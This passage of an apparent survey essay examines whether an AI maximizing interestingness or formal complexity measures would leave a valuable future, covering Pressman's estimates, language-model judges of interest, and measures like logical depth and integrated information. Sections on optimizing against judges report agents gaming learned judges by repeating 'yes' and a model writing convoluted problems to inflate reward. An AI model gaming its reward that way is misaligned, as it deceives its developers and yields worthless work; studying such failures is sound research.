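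Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs to want much stranger and more complicated things than cheesecake. They conclude that a mind can be a superb learner and still leave a dull universe. The cheesecake AI would have learned every technology with the slightest chance of helping it, and would know that people would find its life boring. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* addresses whether an AI that makes titanium cubes would get tired of them. It answers that by default the AI wouldn't experience boredom, and that if it did, it would be bored by different things than people are.

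This is a strong argument against the idea that intelligence brings a love of variety with it, but it does not apply to an AI built to want compression progress for its own sake. A second identical cheesecake would teach that AI nothing, so it would look for something else. Against that design, the critics have to rely on their other claim, that the AI would be interested in things not worth learning.

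### If the exploring never ends

The best reply to the cheesecake case is that the real world isn't like a fixed list of recipes. *against against boredom* argues that an agent can recognize a peak only by walking far enough away from it, and that the landscape can change, as it did for the dinosaurs. An agent that settled permanently would eventually be in trouble. In *varieties of doom*, Pressman expects AIs to have some form of boredom for a related reason, to keep them from getting stuck in loops.

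The model can allow for recipes going out of date. If they all do so after every million cheesecakes, the AI has to keep restarting its search and never finishes exploring, but it still tries only 1,413 new recipes per million cheesecakes. If they go out of date after every 100, the best plan is to try about 13 new recipes each time. How much the AI has to vary what it makes therefore depends on how fast things change compared with how fast it uses them. An AI that controlled most of what happened around it could probably keep things fairly stable.

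Mathematics may be inexhaustible even if nothing changes. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky uses the busy beaver function, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber used as a scale for stagnation. For machines of the five smallest sizes, the longest running times before halting are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps, and the sixth time is too large to write out. Because the function is uncomputable, larger machines seem to keep doing things that no earlier lesson covers, though Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. This would give an AI that loves learning something to do forever, but an AI that wants cheesecake would study these machines only if the answers improved its cheesecake.

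### How much a simple rule might capture

A defender of simple rules can also point out that the two sides agree on a lot. The game designer Raph Koster uses a rule very like Schmidhuber's to explain why adults don't play tic-tac-toe, whose patterns are too easy for them. Yudkowsky's account of the middle level, where things stay interesting as long as they have something new to teach, is nearly the same. People with such different aims arrived at much the same rule, so it probably describes a large part of human interest.

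A game designer who uses a simple rule for what is interesting to improve games can drop any that players dislike. An AI that maximized the rule would have no such check. It would look for whatever scored highest, which might be something like Yudkowsky's example of encrypting data and revealing the key to itself. The rule also doesn't explain why people would rather learn some things than others, or why they would rather learn them together.

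How much this would matter depends on which parts of human interest the rule left out. Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect humor, whose evolutionary purpose scientists still debate, to survive under AIs with very different goals. A civilization that made discoveries, fell in love and wrote novels but never laughed would have lost something precious, though few people would call it worthless. Living through the same moment forever would be a far greater loss, because almost nothing else would remain. A simple rule could therefore leave out much of human interest and still produce a future worth having, as long as it captured the parts that most of the others depend on.

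In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that rushing to build AI could produce curious, conscious beings who kill everyone and then create a magnificent civilization and art of their own. They would consider this less tragic than a lifeless universe, but they think it quite unlikely, because even an AI that started out with some of the machinery of consciousness would probably discard it for more efficient ways to do the same work.

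## The view that AI trained on human culture would share our sense of what is interesting

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to discard whatever human-like curiosity it acquired. The AI developer John David Pressman thinks AIs descended from today's language models would probably keep it, because an agent without boredom or a drive to learn doesn't work very well. Some researchers who build self-teaching agents make the weaker claim that language models have picked up a sense of what is worth doing from human writing. Pressman's claim is about what AIs will want, but experiments so far have mostly tested what they can recognize as interesting.

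### Why a working agent might get bored

In *Varieties of Doom*, Pressman takes Yudkowsky's description of a good future, "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", and asks how likely AI successors are to fit each part of it.

Pressman's case for boredom starts from a common fault in language models. A model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Once it has repeated a phrase, another repetition becomes more likely, and it can end up writing the same word forever. An agent that does this is useless, so its builders have to include something that breaks the loop. Pressman suspects that human boredom is largely the same kind of device working over many timescales, or else a drive to explore more when we stop learning. He gives a 90% chance that AI successors would have boredom, and doesn't go higher because we wouldn't value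 some versions of it.

Pressman gives the same chance to active learning, in which an agent seeks out things to learn that suit its current abilities. People do this, and so do several successful AI agents, such as Voyager, which plays *Minecraft*. He also links learning to fun. People play video games for hours without expecting money or status, and he thinks the games appeal to the part of us that acquires skills. AIs that had fun this way would probably want company, and would have to make sure that the other players were enjoying the game too.

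| Property of AI successors | Pressman's estimate |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.8 |
| There is more than one of them | 0.9 |
| They care about each other | 0.99 |
| They get bored | 0.9 |
| They don't simply seize control of their own reward signal | 0.8 |
| They keep learning actively | 0.9 |
| All six, multiplied together | 0.46 |

Pressman lowers the result to about one third because the list is incomplete. He gives a 50% chance that AIs would feel they had a will of their own, but he doesn't count it because he thinks the future could be good without that feeling. He warns readers not to take the numbers literally.

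One reader objected that multiplying the estimates is correct only if the properties are independent. That matters less than it might seem, because if each estimate is right, the chance of having all six must be between about 0.29 and 0.8. The upper limit is the chance of the least likely property, and the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the chances of each one failing. If the properties tend to occur together, the chance of having all six is above 0.46.

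Pressman's other calculation depends much more on the failures being independent. He multiplies the six chances of failure and gets about a 4 in 10 million chance that AI successors keep nothing of value. Another reader pointed out that if there is only one AI, it has nobody else to care about, so the 0.01 chance of not caring should be 1, which makes the result 100 times larger. If a single cause could produce all the failures, the chance could be as high as 10%.

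Yudkowsky would also argue that a future can lose nearly all its value by missing one essential ingredient, even if it doesn't lack all six properties. The chance of an almost worthless future would then be at least 54% (1 − 0.46). Another reader pointed out that an AI could be self-aware, coordinate with others, avoid loops and never stop learning while filling the universe with paperclips.

Breaking a language model out of loops is also much easier than making it bored in the way people are. A simple fix is to make the model less likely to choose words it has just used, but this rule penalizes the repetition in a good chorus along with the repetition in a loop. It would also allow Yudkowsky's video game level to be played forever in slightly different colors. And the cheesecake AI isn't stuck in a loop, because it repeats itself on purpose.

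To share our boredom, an AI would need something like our idea of what counts as repetition. Pressman thinks language models are good at acquiring such ideas, because models that learn about the same world tend to represent it in similar ways. He notes that Bostrom wrote in 2014 as if programmers would have to define happiness in code. A language model now has a fairly good concept of happiness long before it is powerful, so its builders could use that concept to specify a goal. The same could be true of interestingness. Pressman does not think this will happen by itself, and he accepts that AIs that represent the world similarly can still have very different goals.

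### A language model in place of a formula

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge what is interesting, because formulas for interest had kept failing. Learning progress helps an agent avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard, but not pointless ones, so a household robot could spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly new ways. Researchers had also tried many measures of novelty and diversity, but agents could often satisfy them with trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that people constantly write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have absorbed much of their sense of what is interesting.

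They first tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They combined 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent was certain to fail. One version of the agent practiced tasks at random, and another favored those on which it was making progress. A third did the same, except that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, picked out the boring tasks and the system made the agent 1,000 times less likely to practice them. They trained each version ten times, for 100 million steps each time, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

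| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The agent with the judge learned more tasks of both kinds. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks such as opening a door then picking up a ball, the three versions learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the judge with their own labels, the results hardly changed, so the model's judgments must have matched theirs on most tasks.

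But these were easy cases, because the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were mostly obvious repetitions. (In further tests, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks, or the same task in different words.) The list of tasks was also fixed, so the agent could not invent one that would fool the judge. In a third setting, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent again learned more tasks than it did without GPT-4's suggestions.

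Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let a language model create whole simulated worlds by writing their code. The system works in a cycle:

1. A language model looks at an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed, and proposes a new one.
2. It writes the code for the world and for the robot's reward.
3. A second judge compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
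4. The robot trains, a program checks whether it succeeded, and the task goes into the archive.

In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training and assumed success. That run began with three simple tasks and went on to produce ball games with moving targets, deliveries and journeys across moving platforms.

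Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that had no judge. When they arranged all the tasks on a map by meaning, the full system covered significantly more squares. It also had more tasks that counted as learnable, solved and interesting. However, a language model decided which tasks were interesting, which favors a system that uses a language model to choose them. The 50 people in the study judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time, but they weren't asked whether the tasks were interesting.

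### Which mathematics is worth doing

Mathematics is a good place to compare human and machine taste because a computer can prove endless true statements that nobody wants, such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), a language model writes short programs that score how interesting a mathematical idea is, and a search keeps the ones that best guide another program toward mathematics people already know. Human taste enters through that choice of target, so the resulting scores might not work well for ideas that no mathematician has had. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) addresses the problem for open-ended exploration and cites both Schmidhuber's theory and OMNI.

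In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online and had each rate how interesting 10 mathematics problems were, from 0 to 100, after at least a minute's thought. The problems came from a set of 18, which were either from American school contests or variants of contest problems. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

The models' ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings (an R² of 0.48 to 0.78). When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two random groups, the R² between the groups was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average person's interest about as well as a group of other people did.

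The models were much worse at reproducing how people differ. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points on the 100-point scale one set of ratings would have to shift to match another.

| Compared with people's ratings | Average distance in points |
|---|---|
| Ratings by other people | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B, a small model | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 21.9 |
| Four models pooled, including Mistral 7B and o3 | 9.1 |

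Reasoning models also came close to equating interest with difficulty. Their ratings of the two had an R² of 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole range from unimportant to very important. Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers for each quality.

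The most worrying result is that models' ratings of interestingness matched people's poorly on problems that models had written. Three models wrote 90 problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated the rest without knowing where they came from. People found many of them interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63. But the model whose ratings best matched theirs had a correlation of only 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. The models that had judged human-written problems well did no better than the others on these.

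This was a small study of contest problems, and models have improved since. But an AI that chose its own projects would mostly be judging ideas from AIs, and agreement with people was weakest on those ideas. Herrmann and Schmidhuber similarly doubt whether a language model could tell promising ideas from dead ends in areas where people have not yet developed intuitions.

### The river of time

Even if AIs agreed with us about how interesting every poem, game and theorem is, they could still fill the universe with copies of one favorite, the future Yudkowsky warns about in *Value is Fragile*. So the variety of their output also matters.

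Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for the same meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a page about wealth and self-help. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

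Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Answers to different requests, such as a metaphor about time and a blurb for a new religion, have almost nothing in common, so nearly any two answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. They therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had an average similarity score of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is probably real but smaller than that study suggested.

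They also found no second large group of metaphors. Among 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving, with the rest spread over many small groups. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% compared time to a river.

Whether that is too many rivers depends on how people would answer. The river metaphor is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may simply be faithful to human writing. Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from people online, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

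Prompting can make models use less common ideas more often. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images who avoids clichés. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over 12 topics, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Pressman could say that a little boredom would have much the same effect. An AI that always chose the metaphor with the highest score would choose the same one every time, however good its taste. To avoid that, its judge must take account of what already exists, as OMNI-EPIC's judge does with its archive.

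A single score also leaves out disagreement between people. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of the models' answers, with 25 people judging each item. Automatic judges matched the average human rating noticeably less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. An AI that relied on such a judge might therefore give everyone answers suited to whichever taste the judge scored highest.

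### When something optimizes against the judge

Most of these studies tested a judge on fairly ordinary examples, which would rarely reveal an unforeseen maximum. Suppose a judge agrees with people about everything except one item in 100,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. A test on 1,000 random items would miss this flaw 99% of the time. An optimizer searching for the highest-scoring item would be far more likely to find it.

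| Items the optimizer looks through | Chance that it picks a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

Pressman has met this problem in his own work on training agents. When a language model is asked whether an agent did well, the agent can get it to answer "yes" by writing "yes" over and over. He says this starts as a slight habit and grows into a strategy. He expects "bad results" when anyone naively trains an AI against a learned judge. His remedy is to start with tasks whose results a program can check, so that the AI learns not to cheat before it faces vaguer goals. That seems sensible for coding or arithmetic, but it is unclear how a program could check that something is interesting.

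Similarly, an attacker can make an image-recognition program mistake an apple for a dog by adding faint noise to the photograph. Pressman is encouraged by newer training methods that make this much harder. With one of them, the noise that makes the program mistake one handwritten digit for another also makes it look like the other digit to people, which suggests that the program now distinguishes digits more as we do. A reader replied that even slight optimization brings out the ways these programs differ from people, and that the improvement depends on a special requirement that the program give consistent results at different levels of blur. Researchers would have to find the equivalent requirement for judging what is interesting.

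*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which one model trained for a long time on rewards that depended on another model. A language model called the Conjecturer writes mathematical problems, and a second, the Solver, tries to prove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Conjecturer gets the highest reward for problems that the Solver can prove only occasionally. For example, if the Solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

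With this reward alone, the Conjecturer learned to make problems hard by making them convoluted. Eventually, over 80% of its problems asked for a proof that at least one of two or more statements was true, and their conclusions grew very long. These problems did not help the Solver with the 3,323 target problems, which ranged from school to undergraduate level.

Bailey and colleagues then added a third model, the Guide, which scores each new problem from 0 to 1 for how clearly it is stated and how relevant it is to a problem the Solver has not yet solved. The system multiplies this score by the original reward. In the example above, a clean problem scored 0.9 would earn 0.79, while a tangled one scored 0.1 would earn 0.09. The Guide did not change during training, so the Conjecturer had 200 rounds to find its weak spots.

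The Guide does not seem to have been seriously fooled. Its scores stayed high, and the share of either-or problems stayed close to that in the original collection. A fooled judge would also give high scores, but the Solver's results are independent evidence. By the end, the Solver solved more of the target problems than a model almost 100 times its size did with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited training, it would solve 7% more than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

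This is encouraging, but the researchers had already watched a long test run, picked out bad problems and told the Guide to mark down others like them. To do that, they had to recognize bad problems, which would be harder with an AI that was much better at mathematics than they were. The Guide also judged whether problems were clear and useful for a given purpose, which is easier than judging whether they were interesting. People had set that purpose by choosing the target problems.

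Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, address the same drift toward artificial complexity. They treat theorems as points in a network and prove that, if the network is well connected, a system that proposes new theorems by moving through it at random can increase the number it has proved exponentially. To keep the theorems from becoming needlessly complicated, they propose a measure of how diverse the theorems are and a method that increases this diversity step by step. Zhang and colleagues' objection to earlier measures also applies to this one, since an optimizer may find trivial ways to satisfy it.

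### What would show that the judge holds up

A convincing test would keep the judge fixed and train another model against it for, say, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds. At each stage, people would rate a random sample of the results alongside good human work of the same kind, without knowing the source of either. If their ratings kept rising with the judge's scores, or at least leveled off high, the judge's sense of interest would have survived that much optimization. If the judge's scores kept rising while people's ratings fell, it would have failed, and the point where they diverged would show roughly how much optimization it could withstand.

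Several details would matter:

- The researchers should not repair the judge along the way, because nobody could do so for a maximizer more capable than its makers.
- People should rate whole collections as well as single items. A thousand excellent metaphors about rivers would pass a test of single items and fail a test of variety.
- The test should include fields that the judge's training data hardly covers, since an AI that kept exploring would soon reach some.
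- Someone would have to make sure that the raters were people, given what Schaeffer and colleagues suspected about theirs.

Human raters can also be fooled, since a model that optimized hard enough might find things that, like a slot machine, fascinate them for ten minutes but have no lasting value. Longer-term evidence would be better, such as whether mathematicians still use a theorem five years later or whether readers return to a story. Even a good result would apply only to the amount of optimization tested, and a superintelligence could search much further.

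## Whether noise and empty computation score highest on measures of complexity

Unlike a learned judge of interest, a formal measure of complexity has an explicit definition, so we can look for a pattern that scores extremely well on it and ask whether we would want an AI to fill the universe with that pattern. Most of these measures answer scientific questions, such as what increases when life develops on a lifeless planet, and their inventors did not intend them as goals for an AI. But anyone who wants an AI to maximize complexity needs one of these measures or a better one.

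### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that comes up heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits per toss, because long runs of heads take little space to record. Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a telephone line needs, and his formula works very well for that. But entropy is highest when every outcome is equally likely, so an AI that maximized it would produce the white noise that Schmidhuber's agent finds boring.

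Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, applies to single strings instead of random processes, but it is also highest for noise. Suppose a novel consists of 500,000 letters and spaces. A good file compressor might need about 2 bits for each, or 1 million bits in all. The same number of letters and spaces typed at random would need log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits each, or about 2.4 million in all. An AI that maximized Kolmogorov complexity could therefore raise its score by replacing every book in a library with random typing. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that a measure of what people mean by complexity should be low for both simple things and random ones.

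The IBM physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, considers measuring an object's complexity by how much information its distant parts share. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal have the same genome, so they share perhaps a hundred million bits, whereas two samples of air share almost nothing. But if you hit a piece of glass with a hammer, the broken surfaces match each other atom by atom, so the fragments share a great deal of information even though breaking the glass took only a moment. Bennett also imagines copying random DNA with enzymes and stirring it into a soup, so that any two spoonfuls share a lot of information. An AI that maximized shared information would only need to generate random data and store copies of it everywhere.

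### Logical depth

Bennett prefers logical depth, the time a computer needs to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it. He defined it formally in 1988 to measure the evidence within an object that it has a long and eventful history. A fossil is deep because its shape makes sense only as the result of a long evolution. A lump of volcanic rock may be just as old, but it is shallow because a computer could recreate its uneventful history quickly.

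A million zeros and a million coin flips are both shallow, because a short program prints the zeros quickly and the shortest program for the coin flips just copies them out, which is also fast.

Logical depth also works where other measures fail. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, considers a second Earth where a pseudorandom stream computed from a short seed decides everything that chance decided on ours. He notes that the living things there would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as the ones we know.

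In the slides for his talk *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) suggests depth as a measure of good that doesn't put humans at the center. On this view, a good deed adds something to the universe that would be hard to replace. Books, genomes, ecosystems, thoughts and emotions all have value, and it is especially bad to destroy the last copy of a good book or the last member of a species. Depth fits what many people feel about extinction much better than description length does.

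Bennett himself raises two problems with the idea. First, a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He answers that we should count the consequences, since the bomb on Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts, relationships and artifacts that nobody could recover, even in principle. Second, many copies of a book are hardly deeper than one, although we would like to think that many happy people are much better than one. He answers that people's experiences overlap very little. Someone in the audience asked whether the same was true of trees, and Bennett guessed that individuality fades away somewhere between humans and bacteria. He doubted that an ethics based on mathematics would appeal to many people.

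His answers mostly concern what to protect. A maximizer would also look for the deepest thing it could make, and Bennett's own proof that deep objects exist supplies a candidate. A simplified version works like this:

1. Choose a length, say 10,000 bits, and a time limit T, say 2^10,000 steps.
2. Run every program shorter than 10,000 bits for T steps.
3. List all the 10,000-bit strings that these programs print.
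4. Print the first 10,000-bit string, in numerical order, that is missing from the list.

There are fewer than 2^10,000 programs, so by the same counting argument as for coin flips, at least one of the 2^10,000 possible strings must be missing from their output. The search program that prints this string can be perhaps 3,000 bits long, since it contains only the instructions and two numbers. But every program shorter than 10,000 bits needs more than T steps to print the string. The string is therefore extremely deep, because producing it faster takes a program about 7,000 bits longer than necessary.

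The string also has no subject matter, and its only special property is that no short program printed it in time. Apart perhaps from some zeros at the beginning, it would look like coin flips, because if it had a pattern that a fast program could exploit, the string would have been on the list.

Bennett calls such a search "utterly nonphysical". The number of programs to run in this version has more than 3,000 digits, so no AI could carry out the search. An AI with a fixed amount of time and memory would reach less depth, and how much it could reach depends on Bennett's slow growth law.

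### The slow growth law

The law is that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. If a fast process did turn a shallow object into a deep one, a short program could make the shallow object quickly, run the process, and produce the deep object soon afterwards. But by definition, no short program can make a deep object quickly.

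Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. If nothing living gets in, the flask will not fill with bacteria overnight, though the laws of thermodynamics would allow it. If one bacterium gets in, there are billions by morning. Depth hardly increases in that time, because the first bacterium already contained the evidence of billions of years of evolution.

Depth is therefore evidence of computing time. Nobody can produce a deep object without doing the work or getting it from someone who did. But depth measures only the amount of computing, so a million hours of pointless work count as much as a million hours of medical research.

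The law also implies that an AI can't make anything much deeper than the number of steps it computes. Bennett argues that computers could make deep objects efficiently if strong pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. An AI could therefore make a very deep object by scrambling its memory over and over for a billion years and keeping the final state, which would be as worthless as the encrypted data in Yudkowsky's objection to Schmidhuber. Using the same computers to write novels or study the history of life would probably give no more depth, and would give less if any of that work could be done by a quicker method.

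An AI whose only goal was to preserve depth might not be much better. During the lecture, Bennett showed a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel. He called it "trivial and worthless", but said it was so unlikely to exist without a civilization that it had probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization itself. Asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada, he replied that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". An AI with this goal could therefore keep the pull-tab and dismantle the palace if it needed building materials.

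### Intricate patterns from simple rules

Depth can also be low for things that look complex. Aaronson and colleagues object that some short programs produce extremely complicated behavior in very little time. One example is Rule 110, on which Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested their theory. It is a cellular automaton in which each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells change according to the same simple rule. A cell becomes white if it and both its neighbors have the same color, or if only its left neighbor is black. Otherwise it becomes black.

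A cell and its two neighbors can have eight combinations of colors, so 8 bits are enough to specify the whole rule. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a striped background crossed by irregular structures that move, collide and leave debris behind.

Running a cellular automaton with a row of 10,000 cells for 10,000 steps takes 100 million updates, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. Printed at one millimeter per cell, the resulting pattern would cover a square 10 meters wide. Its Kolmogorov complexity is a few hundred bits and its depth is at most about 100 million steps, so it is fairly simple by both measures, though few people who saw it would agree. If a goal rewarded intricate appearance instead, an AI could satisfy it by covering planets with printouts like this.

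Stephen Wolfram, who numbered these rules in the 1980s, argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that almost every system whose behavior is not obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other. If this unproved hypothesis is true, Rule 110 and the weather are as computationally sophisticated as the human brain. Wolfram has since concluded that complicated behavior is not a sign of purpose. He thinks purpose does not exist in the abstract and that our own purposes come from our biology and history. If he is right, sophisticated behavior is too common to make a future valuable, since even a turbulent stream has it.

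### Separating pattern from chance

Other researchers have tried to count only the part of a description that isn't random. In 1987 the computer scientist Moshe Koppel defined sophistication, which divides a description of a string into two parts. The first part describes a set of similar strings, called the model. The second part picks out the string from that set. If S is the model and contains |S| strings, the total length is

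K(S) + log₂ |S|

Among the models for which this total is close to the shortest possible, sophistication is the smallest K(S).

For a million tosses of a coin that comes up heads 70% of the time, the model is the set of all sequences of a million tosses with the same number of heads. A program that describes this set takes perhaps a few hundred bits, and picking out the right sequence takes another 881,000. The sequence therefore has a high Kolmogorov complexity but a sophistication of only a few hundred bits. Fair coin flips also have low sophistication, because the set of all sequences of a million tosses is a good model for them.

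Aaronson and colleagues think that sophistication separates interesting from random information more cleanly than any other measure, but it is hardly ever large in nature. If a short program with access to random numbers produces something, then "a typical result of this program" is almost always a good, short model of it. The laws of physics and the state of the early universe may well have a short description. If they do, a rainforest and a heap of gravel both have low sophistication, and so would almost anything an AI built, since it would also be a typical result of those laws and that early state.

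Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to get one is an argument similar to Bennett's search. The argument rules out every string that simpler models describe well and keeps the first one left, so the result, as in Bennett's search, is special only because simpler models don't describe it well.

Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities. A jaguar has many regularities, including its anatomy and hunting habits, whereas a gas has very few. The measure agrees well with common sense, but somebody has to decide what counts as a regularity. Gell-Mann seems to have seen this difficulty, because in the discussion after Bennett's lecture he asked people who care about short messages to state at the start which language they use and how much detail they ignore.

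If any pattern that recurs often enough counts as a regularity, an AI could raise effective complexity by inventing a million random ten-character passwords and painting each one on a thousand walls. Describing the repeated passwords would take about 60 million bits, and none of it would be worth knowing. Effective complexity gives much better answers if it counts only patterns that matter to people. But those answers then depend mostly on a person's judgment of what matters, and a designer would still have to get that judgment into the AI.

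### The coffee automaton

The computer scientist Aaronson, the physicist Carroll and Ouellette, then a student, wanted a measure of complexity that they could compute. They tested one on a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid of cells with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped two neighboring cells with different contents. In a second version, each cream particle moved independently, one cell in a random direction at every step, and any number of particles could share a cell.

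To measure complexity, Aaronson and colleagues blurred the picture and then compressed it:

1. They replaced the value of each cell with the average over a small square around it.
2. They rounded each average to one of three shades: mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed.
3. They compressed the result with gzip, a standard file compressor, and took the size of the file as the complexity.

The size of the compressed file without any blurring served as their estimate of entropy.

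Entropy rose as the liquids mixed, then leveled off. Complexity rose, peaked while the cup was half mixed, and then fell. Doubling the width of the cup roughly doubled the peak complexity and roughly quadrupled both the highest entropy and the time needed to reach that peak.

Part of this came from the rounding. Where the cream shades smoothly into the coffee, one row of cells lies on the border between two shades, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other. The compressor then has to record a random-looking row that has no real structure. Aaronson and colleagues therefore used seven shades, and changed any cell within one shade of the most common value in its row to that value. Complexity still rose and fell in the first version of the cup, but it stayed low throughout in the second.

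Aaronson and colleagues proved that the second version never becomes complex. If the particles do not interact, the expected shade of each row follows from the width of the cup and the number of steps, so a program needs little more than those two numbers to draw the blurred picture. For a cup 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, the two numbers take about 20 bits. For the first version they have only a simulation, and a compressor gives only an upper limit on complexity, so they left proving that it becomes complex as an open problem.

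Depth rises and falls in a similar way. Bennett describes a one-dimensional automaton that starts from a regular pattern with one flaw, and structure spreads outward from the flaw. The state gets deeper as long as it contains evidence of its history. After an extremely long time, that evidence has decayed so far that a quick explanation of the state is as good as the true one, and the state is shallow again. He adds that a supply of energy isn't enough to prevent this. The Sun is far from equilibrium, but its hot gas soon loses almost all trace of details such as where last century's sunspots were, while the solid Earth keeps fossils.

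These results fit both Dyson's picture of growing variety and Tegmark's point that a closed system without gravity ends up uniform. But Aaronson and colleagues let their cup mix on its own, whereas an AI would arrange the cells to get the highest score. Blurring removes only noise that is finer than the blur. Suppose the grid is 1,000 cells wide and the blur averages over squares 10 cells wide. The AI could divide the grid into 2,500 squares, each 20 cells wide, and make each one black, white or gray at random. Most of this pattern survives the blur, and recording it takes about 2,500 × log₂ 3, or 4,000 bits. Doubling the width of the grid quadruples this number but only doubles the peak for swirling cream. On a large enough grid, the random squares would therefore score higher than any natural cup of coffee.

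### Integrated information

Someone who values complexity because it seems to go with minds might prefer to maximize integrated information (Φ, or phi), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness. It measures how much a system works as a whole rather than as a collection of separate parts.

Aaronson's *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) sets out a simplified version of Φ. For each way of dividing the system into two parts, A and B, the total is the number of bits of B's next state that would become random if A's present state were random, plus the number of bits of A's next state that would become random if B's were. Φ is the total for the weakest division, allowing for how little small parts can exchange. Two bits that copy each other at every step have a Φ of 2, while two bits that each keep their own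 value have a Φ of 0.

Aaronson then described a machine that holds a long list of numbers and only multiplies it by a fixed matrix. He chose the matrix so that each part of the output depends on each part of the input about as strongly as possible. DVD players use much the same mathematics to correct errors. The machine's Φ is half the information it holds. With a list of about 10^14 numbers, which he thought existing computers could manage, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

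Tononi accepted the conclusion in a reply that Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi added that even a plain square grid of XOR gates is conscious if it is large enough. (An XOR gate gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.) The Φ of such a grid is about the square root of the number of gates, so a Φ of 10^14 would take 10^28 gates. At a million atoms per gate, that would be nearly half a million tonnes of silicon. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) notes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the grid has the same Φ even if all its gates are at 0 and nothing ever changes.

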